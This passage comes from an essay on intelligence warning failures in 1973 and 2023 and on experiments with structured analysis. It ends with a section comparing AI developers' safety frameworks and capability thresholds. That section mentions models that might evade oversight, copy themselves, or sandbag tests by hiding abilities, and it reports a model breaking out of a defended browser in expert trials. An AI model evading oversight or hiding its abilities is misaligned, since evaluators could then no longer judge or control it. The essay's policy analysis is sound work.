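6. Check whether the result depends on a few critical items.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name indicators to watch for in future.

Here is a small version for October 1973, with invented ratings:

| Evidence | Attack | Exercise only |
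|---|---|---|
| Convoys and reservists move to the canal | +2 | +2 |
| Egypt lacks long-range bombers | −2 | 0 |
| Soviet families leave Egypt and Syria | +2 | −2 |
| Egyptian radio traffic is unusually light | +1 | −1 |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−2** | **−3** |

The convoys drop out at step 4, and the table narrowly favours an attack. But an analyst who trusts the Concept might attribute the evacuation to a Soviet mistake and rate it only −1 against an exercise, and might rate the radio traffic as neutral. The exercise column then adds up to −1 and the conclusion reverses. ACH does not keep the Concept from influencing the ratings, but it makes the analyst write them down where a colleague can challenge them, and step 6 should show how much the conclusion depends on the row about bombers.

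A committee of American scientists raised a related objection in the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), that ACH gives no weight to how plausible each hypothesis was before the evidence arrived. In the table above, ignoring prior plausibility does not remove the influence of the Concept, because the Concept comes back as a row of evidence. The committee also pointed out that a government may put its forces on alert because it plans a war or because it hopes to prevent one, and that analysts may miss this unless they estimate how probable the alert is in each case.

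### The trial with 50 analysts

Mandel and colleagues randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months in the job, into two equal groups. One group had just taken a course in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and had to use it. The other took the course after the experiment and worked however they liked.

Each analyst had to judge which of four tribes in an invented region a detained man came from. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, such as speaking a certain language or wearing traditional clothing. The correct probabilities for the four tribes, calculated using Bayes' rule with the characteristics treated as independent, were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

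The analysts who used ACH missed these figures by 26 percentage points on average, and the others by 21. Random numbers would have missed by 33. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other.

Both differences went against ACH, but neither was statistically significant. The data are compatible with any effect on accuracy from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 11. The trial is therefore good evidence that ACH gave no large benefit on this task, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

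ACH did make analysts much better at judging which of the 12 characteristics were useful for telling the tribes apart. The ratings of those who used it had a correlation of 0.68 with the true usefulness, against 0.17 in the other group (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). Yet they didn't turn this knowledge into better probabilities. Mandel and colleagues speculate that working row by row makes analysts think carefully about each item but leaves them with a crude rule for combining the items.

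The two groups also worked more alike than the design intended. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, by Dhami, Belton and colleagues, summarises a later study of the notes both groups wrote during the task. The notes showed that 80% of the untrained group had drawn up an ACH-style table unprompted, and that most of the trained group had counted evidence for a hypothesis as well as against it. The trial therefore mostly compared a course in ACH with habits the analysts already had.

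Simple arithmetic improved the analysts' accuracy more than the course did. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, the average error fell by 35%. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%, and averaging groups of three gave most of the benefit. However, averaging reduced the error of random answers by a similar amount, so only the improvement in ranking the four tribes clearly came from the analysts' knowledge. Averaging also cannot remove an error that everybody shares, such as one caused by a wrong prevailing assumption.

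### The two studies of 2024

Dhami and colleagues then tested the layout of the ACH table on 161 students and staff at a British university. The participants chose between two hypotheses using 12 items of evidence. Some saw an ACH-style table, some saw a table with the hypotheses in rows instead of columns, and some read the evidence as text. Over half of the participants chose as if they had counted only the supporting evidence. Those who saw the hypotheses in rows were less likely to do this, but those who saw the ACH-style table were not.

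A second study by Dhami and colleagues raised doubts about whether analysts need ACH (analysis of competing hypotheses). Of 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets, 66% weighed evidence on both sides, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH recommends. When the researchers altered the credibility of the evidence, almost everyone who had weighed both sides changed their choice. Only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence did, though that group had just nine members.

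These results are encouraging about analysts, but the task did not require participants to interpret the evidence, which is where AMAN went wrong. Dhami and colleagues told participants which items were consistent with which hypothesis, so nobody had to decide whether a convoy meant an exercise or an attack. Participants also did not start with a favourite hypothesis.

### Experiments that began with a belief

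Two earlier experiments first let people form an opinion and then gave them more evidence. In *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989) asked US Army intelligence analysts, working in pairs, which route an enemy would take in a realistic battlefield scenario. The analysts then received three rounds of 15 reports. In each round, three reports supported one of the two likeliest routes, three supported the other and nine were neutral. This even split gave the analysts little reason to become more confident, but their confidence tended to rise whichever route they had chosen. They usually recognised contrary reports as contrary, but gave them less weight than supporting ones. They sometimes took the contrary reports for enemy deception, as Stalin did with the warnings of 1941.

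*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) used a harder problem and also tested ACH. The 24 participants worked for a research company, and half had been intelligence analysts. They had to explain the 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS *Iowa*. Nobody has conclusively established its cause. A crewman might have rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction might have caused a spark, or someone might have sabotaged the gun with a device. The participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds, arranged to favour ramming and sabotage at first and friction by the end.

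Both groups still gave ramming the highest average rating after the last round. Cheikes and colleagues considered this weak evidence that people had clung to their first impression, because participants didn't always agree with the researchers about how strong each item was. The evidence of a bias in weighting was clearer. The more confident participants were in an explanation, the more weight they gave to the next round of evidence for it. But participants reversed the meaning of an item in only 14 of 984 ratings.

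AMAN's analysts seem to have done much the same in their review of 5 October. They conceded that the deployment at the canal appeared offensive but gave this very little weight. A reform that only makes analysts notice contrary signs would not have helped them much.

ACH reduced this bias among participants who had never worked as analysts. The correlation between their confidence and their later ratings of evidence was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. ACH made no significant difference among the former analysts. Each subgroup had only five or seven members, so the contrast between novices and former analysts needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Whitesmith notes that many experiments on such biases used fewer than 50 people, but adds that this does not in itself make them too weak to detect an effect.

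According to *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Whitesmith found in 2019 that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrives.

Some training does improve forecasts. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports on four years of forecasting tournaments, sponsored by American intelligence, that used real political events rather than artificial puzzles. A lesson of less than an hour on common errors in judging probabilities made participants' forecasts 6 to 11% more accurate than those of an untrained group. But this is an average over many questions, so it gives little evidence about the rare question on which almost everybody is confidently wrong.

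### The CIA's Bayesian reports on the Middle East

The CIA's Office of Political Research tried a more mathematical method soon after the Yom Kippur War. From autumn 1974 to June 1976 it issued regular reports that used Bayes' rule to estimate the chance of another Arab-Israeli war. Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, describes the four hypotheses, each covering the next 30 days:

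- Syria, Israel and Egypt planned no major hostilities.
- Syria planned to attack Israel, alone or with other Arab states.
- Israel planned to attack one or more Arab states.
- Egypt planned to renounce its disengagement agreement with Israel.

Each analyst began by giving the four hypotheses probabilities that added to 100%, usually with 70% to 95% on no hostilities. For every report, the analysts then submitted new items they thought relevant, and a coordinator sent everyone the combined list without saying who had contributed what. Working alone, each analyst estimated how probable every item would be if each hypothesis were true. The rule turned these estimates into new probabilities, which the office plotted on a chart.

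Schweitzer illustrates the scoring with only two hypotheses, that Israel was or was not planning a major offensive against Syria. Jerusalem Radio reports that the Israeli finance minister said the economy is in a state of war and scarcity. An analyst puts the probability of such a statement at 0.99 if Israel were planning an offensive and 0.80 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.24, so an estimated 10% chance that Israel is planning an offensive rises to 12%.

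Eleven independent items of that strength would raise the estimate above 50%. An analyst who reads them one at a time could dismiss each as trivial, and the calculation prevents that. The calculation exaggerates the danger if the items share a cause, so Schweitzer's office asked analysts who thought two items overlapped to rate only one.

He had reservations about the method. A few analysts disliked the trend in their results and chose numbers to change it. The office largely stopped this by taking names off the main chart and giving people a separate, signed chart for their hunches. Some participants needed constant retraining to think in probabilities. The reports were at least three days old when readers got them. Israel detected the Soviet evacuation late on 4 October 1973, so on that schedule a report that included it would have reached readers after the war had begun.

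The method also had a weakness as a safeguard against an old assumption. Because the 30-day period kept moving forward, the office dropped older evidence and recalculated from the analysts' intuitive starting figures, which it updated only at intervals. Evidence such as AMAN's January 1973 reports of Sadat's change of policy would eventually have dropped out of the calculation, and would have kept affecting the result only if the analysts had changed their starting figures because of it.

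Schweitzer acknowledged that the reports had successfully predicted only "non-events", since none of the feared hostilities occurred. He found that the calculations moved towards a confident forecast of peace sooner than the analysts' intuition did, which is an advantage when peace continues. In May 1973, AMAN had also been quick to forecast peace. Because the reports covered no war, nobody could tell whether the method would have given warning in time.

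### The 1975 trial for Israel's foreign minister

Early in 1975 Israel's foreign minister, Yigal Allon, wanted his own view of what would happen if Henry Kissinger's talks between Israel and Egypt failed. The CIA expected dire consequences and Israeli military intelligence broadly agreed, but Allon was sceptical. Lanir and Kahneman chose 22 events that might seriously worry a leader, including all-out war, a change of regime in Egypt and the loss of Iranian oil. Their 19 respondents estimated the chance of each event if the talks succeeded, and if they failed in any of four ways. Each interview took about three hours, and the final report had fewer than 2,000 words.

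Lanir and Kahneman addressed strong assumptions directly in one instruction. They told respondents that if something they considered highly unlikely happened, their picture of the situation was probably wrong and they should revise it. An analyst who followed that advice would have lost confidence in the Concept when the Soviet families left.

The probabilities were flawed, and the ministry's readers cared little about them anyway, even about a ten-point rise in the risk of war with Syria. But Allon said a few judgements had surprised him and made him think harder, and respondents said the questions had made them rethink their views. Respondents with access to secret intelligence gave much the same answers as those without it. That may mean that secret intelligence adds little to such forecasts, or only that a sample of 19 was too small to show a difference.

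These are favourable impressions from participants. Lanir and Kahneman had no comparison group and do not report how many of the 22 events happened.

### Devil's advocates and indicators written in advance

None of these trials tested a devil's advocate, although Israeli military intelligence set up a permanent office for that role after 1973. A fair test would give teams of analysts the files of past crises, some that ended in war and some in peace, with the outcomes removed, and assign an advocate to half the teams. It would need to count false alarms as well as missed attacks. The National Research Council explains that two analysts with the same evidence may differ because one understands it better or because one is readier to warn. If an advocate only made a team readier to warn, the team would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms.

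There is almost as little evidence on indicators. Analysts are supposed to name them in step 8 of ACH, and the British analysts who named any were as likely to choose signs that might count against their conclusion as signs that might support it. Nobody then showed them those signs to find out whether they would change their minds. For the CIA's reports, analysts picked out the relevant items and judged their weight as the items arrived rather than in advance.

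In the *Iowa* experiment, some participants recorded their ratings of the evidence as they read it and others only at the end. Among the former analysts, the ratings seemed to depend on what people believed when they first read an item. If that holds more generally, an organisation that wants to protect an indicator from its current beliefs must decide the indicator's weight before the sign appears. In a simple test of this, half the analysts would write down, before the exercise began, how probable each sign was with and without an attack, and the other half would judge the signs as they came. The groups that studied ACH and Bayes' rule did not run such a test.

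### From individual analysts to a whole organisation

Mandel and colleagues expect critics to call their tribal puzzle unrealistic, because real evidence is vague and real hypotheses overlap. They reply that a technique that doesn't help with an easy problem is unlikely to help with a harder one. This is persuasive for ACH as an aid to one person's arithmetic, but less so for ACH as an aid to discussion. Heuer also wanted colleagues to use the table together to find exactly where they disagreed, but the British analysts worked alone.

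The experiments show that a belief can distort how people weigh evidence within two hours, even when they have no career or reputation at stake. AMAN could therefore have made its error without an unusually stubborn chief. But laboratory participants receive all the evidence, and nobody reprimands them for a wrong answer. In 1973 the Concept also affected what Israel collected, since Zeira saw little need to switch on the listening devices, and it helped stop Lieutenant Siman-Tov's memoranda from going further. A technique that improves how an analyst weighs evidence doesn't help with reports that never reach him. If Bar-Joseph is right that by 5 October five of AMAN's six senior analysts already expected war, better reasoning by those analysts would not have changed what the ministers read.

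## Israel's reforms after 1973 and the attack of 7 October 2023

After the 1973 war Israel changed how its intelligence services were organised more than how their analysts worked. It gave ministers estimates besides AMAN's, set up an office to argue against the prevailing view, and adopted a list of war indicators that analysts were to count regardless of what they thought the enemy wanted. On 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after that war began, Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, broke through the Israeli border fence. Its fighters and their allies killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostage. Israeli intelligence had held a detailed plan for such an attack for more than a year. The attack is the best available test of the reforms, but an imperfect one, because some had lapsed by then.

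### The reforms and their decline

The Agranat Commission wanted the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry to have their own research staffs. Oren traces the idea to a 1963 report by Yigael Yadin and another official, which the government never acted on. Yadin revived the idea when he joined the Commission ten years later. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, adds that the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, also gained an analytic department. The Shin Bet and the Mossad could then give political leaders their own estimates as well as raw reports, so ministers who doubted AMAN's assessments could consult another agency.

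Zeira's successor, Shlomo Gazit, created a devil's advocate office inside AMAN, nicknamed *ipcha mistabra* (roughly, "the opposite is true"). Its head later began reporting directly to AMAN's director, which made it harder for the officers he criticised to block his papers.

Bar, a former senior intelligence officer, also describes a warning model in which analysts ticked off war indicators as they observed them. The result determined the estimated probability of war, regardless of what the enemy seemed to gain by it. This would have kept the Concept from influencing that estimate, which is where it did the most harm. Under such a model, the forward movement of Syrian bombers in October 1973 would have counted towards war even if every analyst believed that Egypt was still waiting for aircraft. The model would also produce more false alarms, since a large exercise shares many indicators with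 an invasion. Bar does not say how the model weighted its indicators or allowed for signs with a common cause.

By October 2023, in Bar's account, the agencies had gradually returned to consensus. The devil's advocate unit had fewer officers and a lower-ranking commander, and analysts had largely stopped following the warning model. Bar blames Benjamin Netanyahu's government for much of the failure, so he is not a neutral witness. But *Early Warning Revisited* (Shapira 2025), a study by a retired intelligence colonel published on the army's website, describes a similar loss of interest in warning. One Israeli analyst wrote in 2016 that a war begun by an Arab state had a "very low probability". In 2020 senior AMAN officers described early warning of war as the job intelligence used to have. Officers had also come to think that wars grew out of unintended escalation, in which there is no planned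 attack to detect.

Betts had predicted that busy officials would let such reforms lapse. Shapira's account suggests that Israel's reforms lapsed partly because the army thought the danger had passed, which was true of the danger from Egypt and Syria.

### Why Israel thought Hamas was deterred

After Israel fought Hamas for eleven days in May 2021, its commanders believed Hamas would not risk such punishment again. They also relied on a new barrier, above and below ground, to convince Hamas that raids would fail. Meanwhile Israel let Qatar send money into Gaza, about $30 million a month by Bar's figure, and admitted thousands of Gazan workers. Shapira infers that Israel believed Hamas shared its interest in avoiding war. According to FDD's *'IDF Failed in its Mission to Protect Civilians'* (2025), the army admitted in its first published inquiry that intelligence had taken Yahya Sinwar, the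 Hamas leader in Gaza, for a pragmatist.

AMAN and the Shin Bet were also confident that they could detect a planned Hamas attack. Israel therefore held the same two beliefs as in 1973, that the enemy would not attack and that intelligence would give warning if it did.

The services were alert to the risk of war in general. During 2023 both told the government that Israel's ability to deter its enemies had weakened. In March AMAN revised its annual assessment to warn of war, which Bar says it had never done before. But Brigadier General Amit Sa'ar, who headed its research, expected an attack from the north by the Lebanese movement Hezbollah and its Iranian backers. Two weeks before the attack, the commander of Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, sent his staff a letter warning that the error of 1973 could happen again. Bar writes that the commander did not know about the Hamas plan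 that Israel had intercepted.

### The plan that Israel called Jericho Wall

Hamas began discussing a large attack after the Gaza war of 2014, and a senior commander, Raad Saad, turned the idea into an operational plan. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* reports that Israeli intelligence found an early version in 2018, brought it to Netanyahu's attention, and obtained a detailed one in May 2022. Other accounts date the second discovery a little earlier or later in 2022. According to Jewish Virtual Library, the document proposed attacking on a Saturday or a Jewish holiday. Rockets would cover the assault while drones and snipers disabled the cameras, and the attackers would cross into Israel on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider.

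In Shapira's account, AMAN officials thought the plan "imaginary" because they believed Hamas's military wing could not carry it out. Most senior officers took it as a guide to the forces Hamas hoped to build. In Southern Command's most extreme scenario for a surprise attack, a few dozen attackers crossed at six to eight points. The plan went far beyond this, and officers doubted the plan rather than revise the scenario. The army's Operations Directorate discussed the plan twice in 2022. A Southern Command paper that November devoted one of its roughly 60 pages to a large above-ground assault, which it called a "raid". Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff from January 2023, has said he first heard of the plan after the war had begun.

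Armed groups draw up many plans they never use, so a captured plan is weak evidence that an attack is near. A plan that Hamas had kept for five years, enlarged and rehearsed would be stronger evidence. But some of the senior officers who reviewed the plan in the year before the attack did not know about the 2018 version, according to testimony to an army review panel. Some analysts thought an attack would be ruinous for Hamas. Saad opposed carrying out his own plan for the same reason, but Sinwar overruled him. American analysts in 1950 and British analysts in 1968 had also expected the consequences of an attack to deter the attacker.

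### The people who warned

The panel heard that only two or three fairly junior non-commissioned officers in AMAN insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes an email from one of them, known as V, to the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division and other senior officers. V wrote that Hamas had practised the attack and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper".

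Bar describes a 25-year-old sergeant major who translated Hamas's plan and drew from it a list of indicators that Hamas was about to carry it out. The indicators were fixed in advance, but they remained one analyst's list. Her superiors repeatedly refused to discuss it, then agreed on 28 September to hold a meeting "after the holidays". In 1973 Lieutenant Siman-Tov's memoranda had got no further than his superior. The warnings of 2023 reached senior officers, who still did not act on them.

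Soldiers who watched the border through cameras, most of them young women, reported for months that Hamas was rehearsing assaults on mock Israeli villages. Hamas posted videos of some of these exercises. Bar says that reports from the border reached the Gaza Division but went no further. He attributes this partly to a change in how analysts received reports. Collectors used to pick out the reports they thought important and send them to analysts. Under the new system, reports went into a shared pool that analysts searched for what they needed, and an analyst who thought Hamas was deterred had little reason to search for evidence of an invasion.

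### The last weeks and the final night

In the weeks before the attack the army set up "red teams", groups assigned to challenge its assumptions about Hamas, including the belief that Israel had deterred it. They reported at the end of September that Sinwar was acting pragmatically and did not want escalation, which largely matched the existing intelligence assessment. A further report was due in November.

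The table lists some of the late signs, drawn from Bar, Ynet and Michigan Public's (2025) summary of the Shin Bet's own inquiry.

| Sign | How Israeli officers treated it |
|---|---|
| Mass demonstrations at the border fence | As protests; Hamas used them to place explosives along the barrier |
| Cameras and three observation balloons out of action | The responsible division put off repairs until after the holiday |
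| Unusual movements near the border at about 2 and 4 a.m. | AMAN and the Shin Bet consulted but raised no general alert |
| Hamas members activate Israeli SIM cards in Gaza overnight | A similar number had come into use a year earlier |

At 4.30 a.m. the Shin Bet's chief, Ronen Bar, briefed his deputies, and the service sent a small team south in case of infiltration. The rocket fire began at 6.29. There are conflicting accounts of AMAN's director, Aharon Haliva. Shmuel Bar writes that Haliva was on holiday and that colleagues could not reach him, while Israel National News relays a journalist's report that Haliva turned down a request for a meeting about the SIM cards. Ynet cites reporting that the head of Southern Command, Yaron Finkelman, misread Hamas's raised alert at 3 a.m. in two ways that he had once warned against.

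The SIM cards show most clearly how officers used a precedent. Suppose, using invented figures, that such activations happened on two peaceful nights a year and would happen before half of all real attacks. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5 ÷ (2/365), or about 91. An analyst who had put the chance of a large attack that night at one in 10,000 should have raised it to about 0.9%. That is far too low to predict an attack, but waking the border troops for one night would do so little harm compared with an invasion that even this estimate could justify it.

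Ynet reports that Hamas first meant to attack during the Jewish holidays in autumn 2022 but postponed the attack to prepare its best troops better. If that is right, the SIM card activation a year before the 2023 attack, which the Shin Bet counted as proof that SIM cards were harmless, might have been part of the postponed attack. Ynet's other report says the abandoned dates were spring holidays, in which case the activation did not coincide with them.

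### Four explanations of the failure

Many Israelis call the belief that Hamas was deterred a second Concept. The Center for Israel Education (2025) notes that the Agranat Commission had also found an underestimated enemy, missed signs and unprepared forces. The comparison fits the treatment of the plan well but the final night less well. In 1973 AMAN assessed the chance of war daily and called it low, whereas in 2023, Bar writes, nobody was even discussing an invasion from Gaza. Analysts who are not considering an invasion cannot underweight the evidence for one, because they compare the signs only with lesser threats, such as a local infiltration. Shapira calls this a fundamental surprise, a term from a 1983 book by Zvi Lanir, who had helped run the 1975 trial for Israel's foreign minister. Lanir applied it to the Yom Kippur War, and meant that a whole picture of the world had failed rather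 than a forecast of a date or place.

Other evidence points to a failure of collection. In November 2025, a panel of retired officers under Major General Sami Turgeman, which had reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries, reported that AMAN's narrow model of collection in Gaza had prevented effective alerts, according to Ynet. Israeli intelligence also missed Hamas's earlier preparations to attack. Hamas hid part of its preparations and may have planted false information, which explains why Israel did not know the date, but not why it thought the attack impossible. The panel also found that the Gaza Division had ignored intelligence that should have put it on higher alert, i24NEWS reports.

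Bar puts more weight on the neglected reforms. He thinks the old practice of tracking changes in the enemy's routine radio traffic would probably have given clear warning. Nobody can check this now, and a model built to detect Egyptian divisions might have worked poorly in Gaza. About 5,000 fighters attacked, and many lived near the fence. They did not need to call up reservists or move bridges across a desert, so there were fewer signs to observe.

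The last explanation is government policy. Bar argues that Netanyahu tolerated Hamas in Gaza because a weak Palestinian Authority, the rival body that governs parts of the West Bank, reduced the pressure on him to negotiate, and that intelligence officers then censored themselves to stay useful to him. Bar also says that politicians stopped AMAN's chiefs from briefing the cabinet on their warning of March 2023, and that the army moved troops from Gaza to the West Bank to protect settlers. If so, the policy left Israel more exposed regardless of what analysts believed. It is harder to show that the policy caused the analysts' belief, because army commanders shared it and the detailed plan arrived in 2022, while Netanyahu was out of office.

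### Which remedies the attack tested

Having several agencies did not prevent the failure. AMAN and the Shin Bet both believed that Israel had deterred Hamas. Three agencies that each have a 30% chance of missing a danger will all miss it less than 3% of the time if their errors are independent, but 30% of the time if the errors come from one shared assumption. Oren had written in December 2022, ten months before the attack, that three or four assessments did not guarantee a right decision.

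The red teams also failed on the assumption they had to question. This is only one result, and the teams had only weeks. Ynet does not report whether they had seen the plan or the border soldiers' reports. The attack is weaker evidence about the devil's advocate, because that office had lost staff and rank, and its performance does not show what a strong office would have done.

The warning model had lapsed before the attack, which shows how hard such a model is to maintain through decades in which the feared war does not come. The attack therefore does not test whether counting indicators works. It does not test the sergeant major's indicators either, because no commander had agreed beforehand to act if they appeared.

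Israel had also failed to prepare for an attack without warning, the same failure for which the Agranat Commission had criticised the army in 1974. Bar puts the force on the Gaza border at about two reduced infantry brigades and one armoured battalion. Ynet's *IDF probe* reports that an inquiry into the fall of one border outpost found that the soldiers there had trained mainly for disturbances at the fence. The army now says it will plan on the assumption that war may come as a surprise. Such planning works even when the analysts are wrong, but it requires a larger standing force, and Israel originally chose to depend on warning to avoid that expense.

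### The inquiries and the dispute over a state commission

*The verdict is clear* (Shoval, 2025) reports that the army's 2025 inquiries produced 77 reports by 238 investigators. It also records the complaint that the chief of staff was in effect investigating himself. The Turgeman panel judged that five inquiries needed redoing, and noted that nobody had properly examined how the army handled Jericho Wall. In November 2025, Lieutenant General Eyal Zamir, Halevi's successor, dismissed several senior officers and appointed another retired general, Roni Numa, to investigate the Jericho Wall plan.

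The army declared its inquiries complete at a conference on 4 October 2026. There Zamir gave V a certificate and condemned "the suppression of critical thinking", according to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026). Numa's findings were still unpublished that month. Oren Solomon, a reserve brigadier general who had led one of the army's investigation teams, claimed that the delay protected Zamir and Gadi Eisenkot, who was chief of staff when the first version of the plan turned up. Solomon offered no proof that this was the reason for the delay, and he made the claim shortly before an election in which Eisenkot was running against Netanyahu.

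The army's inquiries did not cover political decisions, but a state commission of inquiry, the kind that Agranat led, could. The judiciary appoints the members of such a commission, which can summon witnesses and make recommendations about named officials, although these do not bind the government. Netanyahu says a state commission would be biased, and wants politicians to choose the members. Benson (2026), in *Knesset takes step toward state inquiry into Oct. 7 attack*, points out that the most recent state commission, on a fatal crowd crush in 2021, held him personally responsible. In July 2026 his coalition's bill for a six-member committee of inquiry passed its first reading in the Knesset, Israel's parliament, in a vote that the opposition boycotted, according to Ettinger (2026), in *Oct. 7 political inquiry bill passes first reading as opposition boycotts*.

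Netanyahu's coalition lost its majority in the election of 27 October, and he stayed on as caretaker. On 25 November the new Knesset voted 65 to 50 for a bill to create a five-member state commission. According to Karmel's *Knesset advances bill establishing state commission of inquiry into October 7 failures*, the commission would cover events from the end of the 2014 Gaza war to January 2026, a period that includes all of Eisenkot's term as chief of staff, and would have to publish an interim report within a year. The bill needed three more readings. A new government could appoint a commission without the bill, but Eisenkot had not yet formed a coalition. His deadline was 6 December, with a possible 14-day extension, according to Arab News' *Israeli opposition advances October 7 attack probe opposed by Netanyahu*.

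## Indicators that AI developers have fixed in advance

When an Israeli sergeant major listed the signs that Hamas was about to carry out its plan, no commander had agreed to act if they appeared. Several AI developers have tried to avoid that problem by publishing lists of dangerous abilities that a future model might have, along with what they intend to do about each. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued its first list in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December.

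### If-then commitments

In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued for wider use of what he called if-then commitments. A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain ability, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. One of his examples was a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. People who disagree about whether that ability is near can still agree on what should happen if it arrives. Sceptics give up little by agreeing, because the promise requires almost nothing of the developer if the ability never appears.

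The commitment is meant to prevent the kind of argument that Israel had to settle during a crisis, when signs that AMAN had ranked in advance had already appeared.

Most of the indicators on the developers' lists are capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer says it will require stronger safeguards. These thresholds don't show whether a model is misaligned, which depends on what it would do with its abilities. A model may be able to break into a bank's computers without any tendency to try. AMAN faced the same problem in 1973, when it knew that the Egyptian army could cross the canal but had to judge whether it would.

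### The main lists

The table compares four texts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the version in force since July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April, and OpenAI has since added rules to it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is the September 2025 version. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act.

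| Text | Indicator | Measurement | Who judges | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Tests and other evidence, set out in a Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Keep safeguards at least as strong as the present ones |
| Anthropic | AI could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | The company's estimate of progress against a baseline | The same two officers | Planned security, monitoring and alignment work; a promised delay only in certain competitive situations |
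| Anthropic | Heavily relied-on AI systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Evidence about abilities and behaviour | The same two officers | Report the risk and the monitoring in place |
| OpenAI | "High" cyber ability: a model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and use of important flaws | Automated tests and expert assessment | An advisory group recommends, company leaders decide, a board committee oversees | Safeguards before release |
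| OpenAI | "Critical" cyber ability: a model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | As above | As above | Halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | A model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out its undermining human control | Early-warning tests | The company's own governance bodies | Automated monitoring of the model's reasoning |
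| EU code | Risk tiers that each developer defines, for dangers that include loss of control | Model evaluations | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office | Proceed only if the developer judges the risk acceptable |

These lists define abilities in advance but mostly don't specify which test results would show that a model has them. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about the evaluations it will use to decide this. In October 2024, the company stopped specifying evaluations in advance. It explained that predefined tests might miss new risks or prove too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Since then, its staff have had to make a positive case about a model's abilities from the best evidence available at the time.

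This is a reasonable response to a fast-changing technology, and an outdated test could be worse than none. But it means people decide how much a result counts after they have seen it, when they may already have a view about whether the model is dangerous. Developers therefore get what Grabo thought most useful about an indicator list, the thinking that goes into writing it, but little of the protection that comes from deciding in advance how much each result should count.

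A developer can also change its mind about the indicator itself. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and keep running on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company replaced that trigger with a "checkpoint" for further evaluation, because it had concluded that the ability did not call for those safeguards at the level originally described. The company may well have been right, but outsiders have trouble telling a justified change from a convenient one, especially when the company making the change benefits from it.

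Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute object to that arrangement as a whole. Their paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), contrasts it with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only estimate a risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. The paper deals mainly with military uses of AI, but the criticism applies to the thresholds above. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a partly favourable review, similarly complains that without a stated level of assurance,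 the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

### Acting when a danger cannot be ruled out

In 1973 the burden of proof fell on anyone who thought war was coming. OpenAI reversed that burden in August 2026 for Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not "rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level, a conclusion it had come to only the night before. OpenAI began to act on that possibility before finishing its tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself).

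According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model later scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, the testers built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-defended web browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. The precautionary classification had given OpenAI more than three weeks' head start on the safeguards.

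The rule works because it takes into account how strong the reassuring evidence is. In an invented example, a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and wants extra safeguards unless it can bring that figure below 5%. It runs a test that every harmless model fails and that a dangerous model fails only one time in ten. If the model fails, the estimate drops to about 4%, and the developer can do without the safeguards. But if there is also a one-in-four chance that a dangerous model would deliberately hide its ability, a failed test lowers the estimate only to about 12%, and the developer still needs the safeguards. OpenAI calls such hiding sandbagging, and its framework provides for either a testing method that overcomes it or a cautious upper estimate of the model's abilities.

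OpenAI's response to Astra was narrower than the framework suggests. The framework commits OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped some of the work and continued the rest under stricter controls. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Whether this met the commitment depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold and whether the new controls amounted to the required safeguards. The August announcements describe the controls in detail but do not settle either question.

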